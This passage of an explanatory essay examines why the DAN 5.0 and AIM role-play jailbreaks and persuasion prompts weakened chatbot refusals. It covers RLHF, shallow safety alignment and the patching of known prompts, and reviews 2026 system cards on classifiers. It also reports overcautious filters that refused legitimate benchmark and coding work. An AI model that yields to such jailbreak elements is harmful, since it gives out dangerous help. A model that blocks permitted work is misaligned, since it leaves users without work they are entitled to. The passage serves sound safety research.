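*Don't Listen To Me* tested which parts of one role-play jailbreak made it effective. The researchers chose the most effective prompt in their collection, in which the model plays an immoral character called AIM. They removed or shortened one element at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation. Changing the character's name made little difference. Removing either the words that described AIM as immoral or the order never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these elements instead of removing them preserved more of the prompt's effect.

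The study counted any reply that wasn't an outright refusal as a success, and AIM is a different prompt from DAN 5.0. But DAN 5.0 had the two elements that mattered most, a character free of rules and an order never to refuse, and it repeated them at length. AIM outperformed the other prompts in the collection, and the study mentions no threat in it. Some of the effect that users attributed to fear may have come from repeating those two elements.

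### Threats, tips and persuasion

Programmers also began adding threats and promises of tips to ordinary prompts in 2023, hoping to get better work from a model. Any success they had would be weak evidence about DAN. An accuracy test measures whether a model can find the right answer, and a threat can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that refuses a request can usually write the text, so a threat would only have to change whether it does. A threat could therefore make refusals less frequent without changing test scores.

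*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, directly measured how persuasion affects a model's willingness to comply. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They made the same requests with and without one of seven principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or shared identity. Over 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% without persuasion to 72.0% with it.

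One of the seven principles, scarcity, involves pressure, though none is a threat. When the prompt gave the model only 60 seconds to help, it agreed to insult the user 85% of the time, compared with 13% when the prompt gave it unlimited time. The deadline was empty, like SessionGloomy's threat, because nothing would have happened after a minute.

Calling someone a jerk is much less serious than giving dangerous instructions, and GPT-4o mini is a small model. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a stricter test on three newer reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every request was about synthesizing a regulated drug or chemical, and each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The starting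 rate is higher than it would be for forbidden questions in general, because the researchers chose substances for which the models complied only some of the time.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that in one case, changing the supposed identity of the person asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. Scarcity had a much smaller effect, raising compliance from 54% to 63% across the three models. One scarcity prompt indicated that the system was about to restart, which is the closest parallel in either study to DAN's possible extinction. But the restart would happen whatever the model did, whereas DAN could supposedly save itself by answering.

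These experiments make it plausible that an empty threat could weaken a refusal, because other cues unrelated to a request's harm did so in controlled comparisons. They can't show how much the tokens added to DAN 5.0, which ran on an older model and also relied on a role and repeated orders. The tokens may have helped somewhat, but nobody has shown that they did, and the prompt's modest success rate gives little reason to think they helped much.

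## Whether fixing known prompts makes refusals robust

OpenAI could stop a particular jailbreak from working without making ChatGPT any better at refusing the same request when it was worded differently. Test results from 2023 suggest that this is mostly what happened with the prompts of DAN's generation. Models from 2026 are much better at resisting jailbreaks that weren't in their training, but their developers still put filters around the most capable ones.

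### What RLHF optimizes

RLHF makes a model score well on average over the prompts that the developer uses in training. In the usual formulation, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a training prompt, y is the model's reply, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives that reply. The model writes the reply with probability π(y | x), and the original model, before RLHF, would have written it with probability π₀(y | x). E is the average over prompts and replies. The second average measures how far the model has moved from the original, and β sets how heavily the developer penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that gets high scores, because the reward model only approximates what human raters think.

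Both averages run over the training prompts. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and one in a million of those prompts resembles DAN 5.0. A model that gave the worst possible reply to every such prompt would lose at most a millionth of a point of average reward. If no such prompts appear in training, refusing or obeying them has no effect on either average. The chatbot's response to them then depends on how well the behavior it learned from other prompts generalizes.

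The penalty causes trouble even for prompts that the training does cover. Take a single prompt with only two possible replies, a refusal and a forbidden answer. The model that maximizes the formula satisfies

π(refusal) / π(answer) = π₀(refusal) / π₀(answer) × exp( (r(refusal) − r(answer)) / β )

Training therefore multiplies the original model's odds of refusing by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. Suppose the factor is 1,000. If the original model was ten times as likely to answer a plain question as to refuse it, the trained model refuses 99% of the time. But a long prompt about a character who obeys no rules might make the original model 10,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse. With the same factor, the trained model refuses only 9% of the time. Preventing this would require the reward model to score the in-character answer far lower than the plain one, which it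 is unlikely to learn to do unless raters have judged many such prompts. These numbers are invented, and real training never reaches the exact maximum, but wording that has no bearing on harm could similarly make a model answer a question it seems to refuse reliably in ordinary use.

### Following instructions against refusing

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for the failures of safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to do several things at once, including following instructions and avoiding harm, and a jailbreak sets these aims against each other. For instance, it may include an instruction about the form of the reply that looks harmless by itself. Training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow this one, which makes it less likely to refuse the rest of the request.

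DAN 5.0 fits this description. Users often asked ChatGPT to play characters, and it was supposed to play them well. SessionGloomy chose a character who never refuses, so ChatGPT couldn't both stay in character and decline a question. The explanation also fits the prompt's uneven record, including its 93 successes in 200 attempts, since ChatGPT could stay in character on some attempts and refuse on others. But it doesn't specify which ChatGPT will do for a particular question, so it is more useful for explaining a jailbreak afterwards than for predicting one.

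The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learned to write from. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), safeguards therefore miss certain unsafe requests that the model can still answer from what it learned earlier. OpenAI's raters may have seen few prompts like DAN in 2022, so this could have contributed too. The taxonomy treats both explanations as a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

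How to fix the problem depends on which explanation is right. If the training examples cover too few kinds of prompts, a developer can add reported jailbreaks and hope to close the gap gradually. A conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests is harder to remove, because people want a chatbot that will follow unusual instructions and play villains in stories.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

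In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues identified a more specific weakness. They compared Gemma and Llama-2, two families of openly available models, with and without safety training, and found that the training often had most of its effect on the first few words of a reply.

A model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with an apology will probably go on to decline, even without safety training. Safety training can therefore produce a complete refusal by changing little more than the opening, and the penalty in the RLHF formula favours such small changes. If a reply opens differently, the model may continue much as the original model would have.

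The answer template in DAN 5.0 steered ChatGPT away from its usual opening. That may have helped the jailbreak, but it wasn't always enough, because one refusal began "As DAN".

Qi and colleagues argued that refusals would be harder to get around if developers protected the opening words of a reply from change. Others have tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a multi-stage training method on three models and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in 200 replies. Between the 20th and 100th word fragments, suppression averaged 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 after standard training. The models also better resisted attacks on the opening words. Developers can therefore make refusals less shallow by changing the training method.

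A model whose refusals are shallow may still have information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the words of the reply itself. A model can therefore have a usable signal that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it. This partly supports Marcus's description of ChatGPT's guardrails as skin deep, but is evidence against his explanation that the model was only matching words.

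### How the known prompts stopped working

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped similar texts into families. They took five prompts from each of 11 major families, paired each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and tried each pairing five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They ran this test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 and also tested a sample of prompts from smaller families.

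| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Major families | Smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.644 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.614 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.162 |

The model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak because many of them were about law, personal finance or political campaigns, which it seldom refused. Liu and colleagues' test had the same problem. The effect of the jailbreaks is clearer in the six categories where the March version answered fewer than 15% of plain questions, including fraud, malware and hate speech. In those categories, the jailbreaks raised the average success rate from about 9% to 60%.

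Jailbreak prompts succeeded about as often in June as in March, so despite four months of publicity, OpenAI had not yet noticeably weakened the major families as a group. Liu and colleagues explain DAN 5.0's low score by saying that OpenAI was already blocking older prompts. That may still be right for DAN 5.0, since an average can hide a change in one prompt.

By November, 39 of the 55 prompts from the major families succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions inside the prompts that no longer worked, and the model refused even to add 1 and 1. The table also shows that in November, a person who used a known jailbreak was about a quarter as likely to get an answer as a person who asked directly. The model seems to have been reacting to the wording of the jailbreak, because a model that judged each request on its merits would have done the sum and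 kept answering the questions about law and finance.

Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trained the model on known jailbreaks or placed a separate filter in front of it. Refusing everything inside a known jailbreak is a reasonable policy, because few people with an innocent question would wrap it in one. But recognizing a jailbreak is a different skill from recognizing a harmful request. Lightly rewording the prompts restored up to about half of the average success they had lost, and three prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

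Public testing did partly repair the product, as hoped. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot copy someone else's prompt, and by the end of 2023 copying had become much less effective. People who could alter a prompt or write a new one were hindered less, and the November results don't show that GPT-3.5 had become better at recognizing harmful requests in an unfamiliar form.

### What newer models refuse by themselves

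OpenAI's later models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 2024 the company introduced deliberative alignment, which trains such models to consider its safety rules as part of that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning helps the models follow specific policies and resist attempts to get around them. This is plausible because a rule against helping with fraud applies however someone words the request, while a habit learned from examples may fail when a new prompt looks different. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and VentureBeat reported that reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

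OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training of the model itself. With GPT-5.6, it had concentrated more on external safeguards.

The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, which OpenAI ran on Astra without its external classifiers. AI attackers had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The test is more informative because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In a further test, other attackers could read Astra's replies and change their approach over several turns. They were also new to Astra and quite different from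 those used in training. Astra had high refusal rates on the fixed set and did better than earlier models against the adaptive attackers.

Astra's training on one set of attacks seems to have helped against others. Shen and colleagues' results had shown no sign of this kind of improvement. However, the new attackers were all AI systems that OpenAI chose, and a person with an original idea might find an attack they all missed.

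A high refusal rate also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. If a model had a 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time. With a 59% chance, it would refuse all ten about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but OpenAI's adaptive test accounts for repetition by counting a success only if the model resists every attack in a series.

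OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks that earlier testing uncovered, to check that they still fail. This is a more systematic version of the patching it did in 2023, and it now tests unfamiliar attacks as well. The company reports that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. In its tests of cyber-related coding, Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version, but also refused more of the legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers harmful requests without jailbreaks in 16 policy areas and seven languages. By itself, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 (96.34%). Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in a matching set.

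Much of the shortfall came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical detail. This looks like a shallow refusal, although Anthropic graded strictly and many of the replies also discouraged drug use. On its website, Anthropic adds written instructions to every conversation. With these, the share of the model's responses that were harmless rose to 99.53%, but it also refused 0.34% of harmless requests. The instructions improve the model's refusals without retraining it or adding a filter.

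### What the filters add, and what they cost

External safeguards in 2023 did little against jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation filter to GPT-3.5, the average success rate fell by 0.091, and two other filters reduced it by 0.030 and 0.019. The moderation filter had a larger effect on the single most effective prompt, lowering its success rate from 0.994 to 0.563.

By 2026 companies relied on such safeguards much more heavily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the main model when a request or reply looks dangerous. Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary is likely to reach only this safe material. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow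 ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range.

Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 and its safeguards together, so their results can't be credited to the classifiers alone. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers produced a working cyberattack in four sessions, but each time they needed a second, weaker model for the critical steps. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information on two of 100 questions that could serve either attack or defence, and on none of 100 harmful ones.

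Anthropic had made a repair similar to the DAN fixes a few months earlier. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything described in the report, and considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and the 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported.

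The wide margin around Fable 5 had already caused problems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. The DAN makers' complaint about needless refusals now applies largely to filters in specialist fields, where the potential harm is much greater than that of a rude joke.

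Anthropic still depends on these filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The company would have less need for this distinction if it trusted the model's own refusals in those fields.

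Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious each one is. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak lets people do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others can find the technique. Anyone could find DAN 5.0 on Reddit, but it would score low for added capability because much of what it produced was made up.
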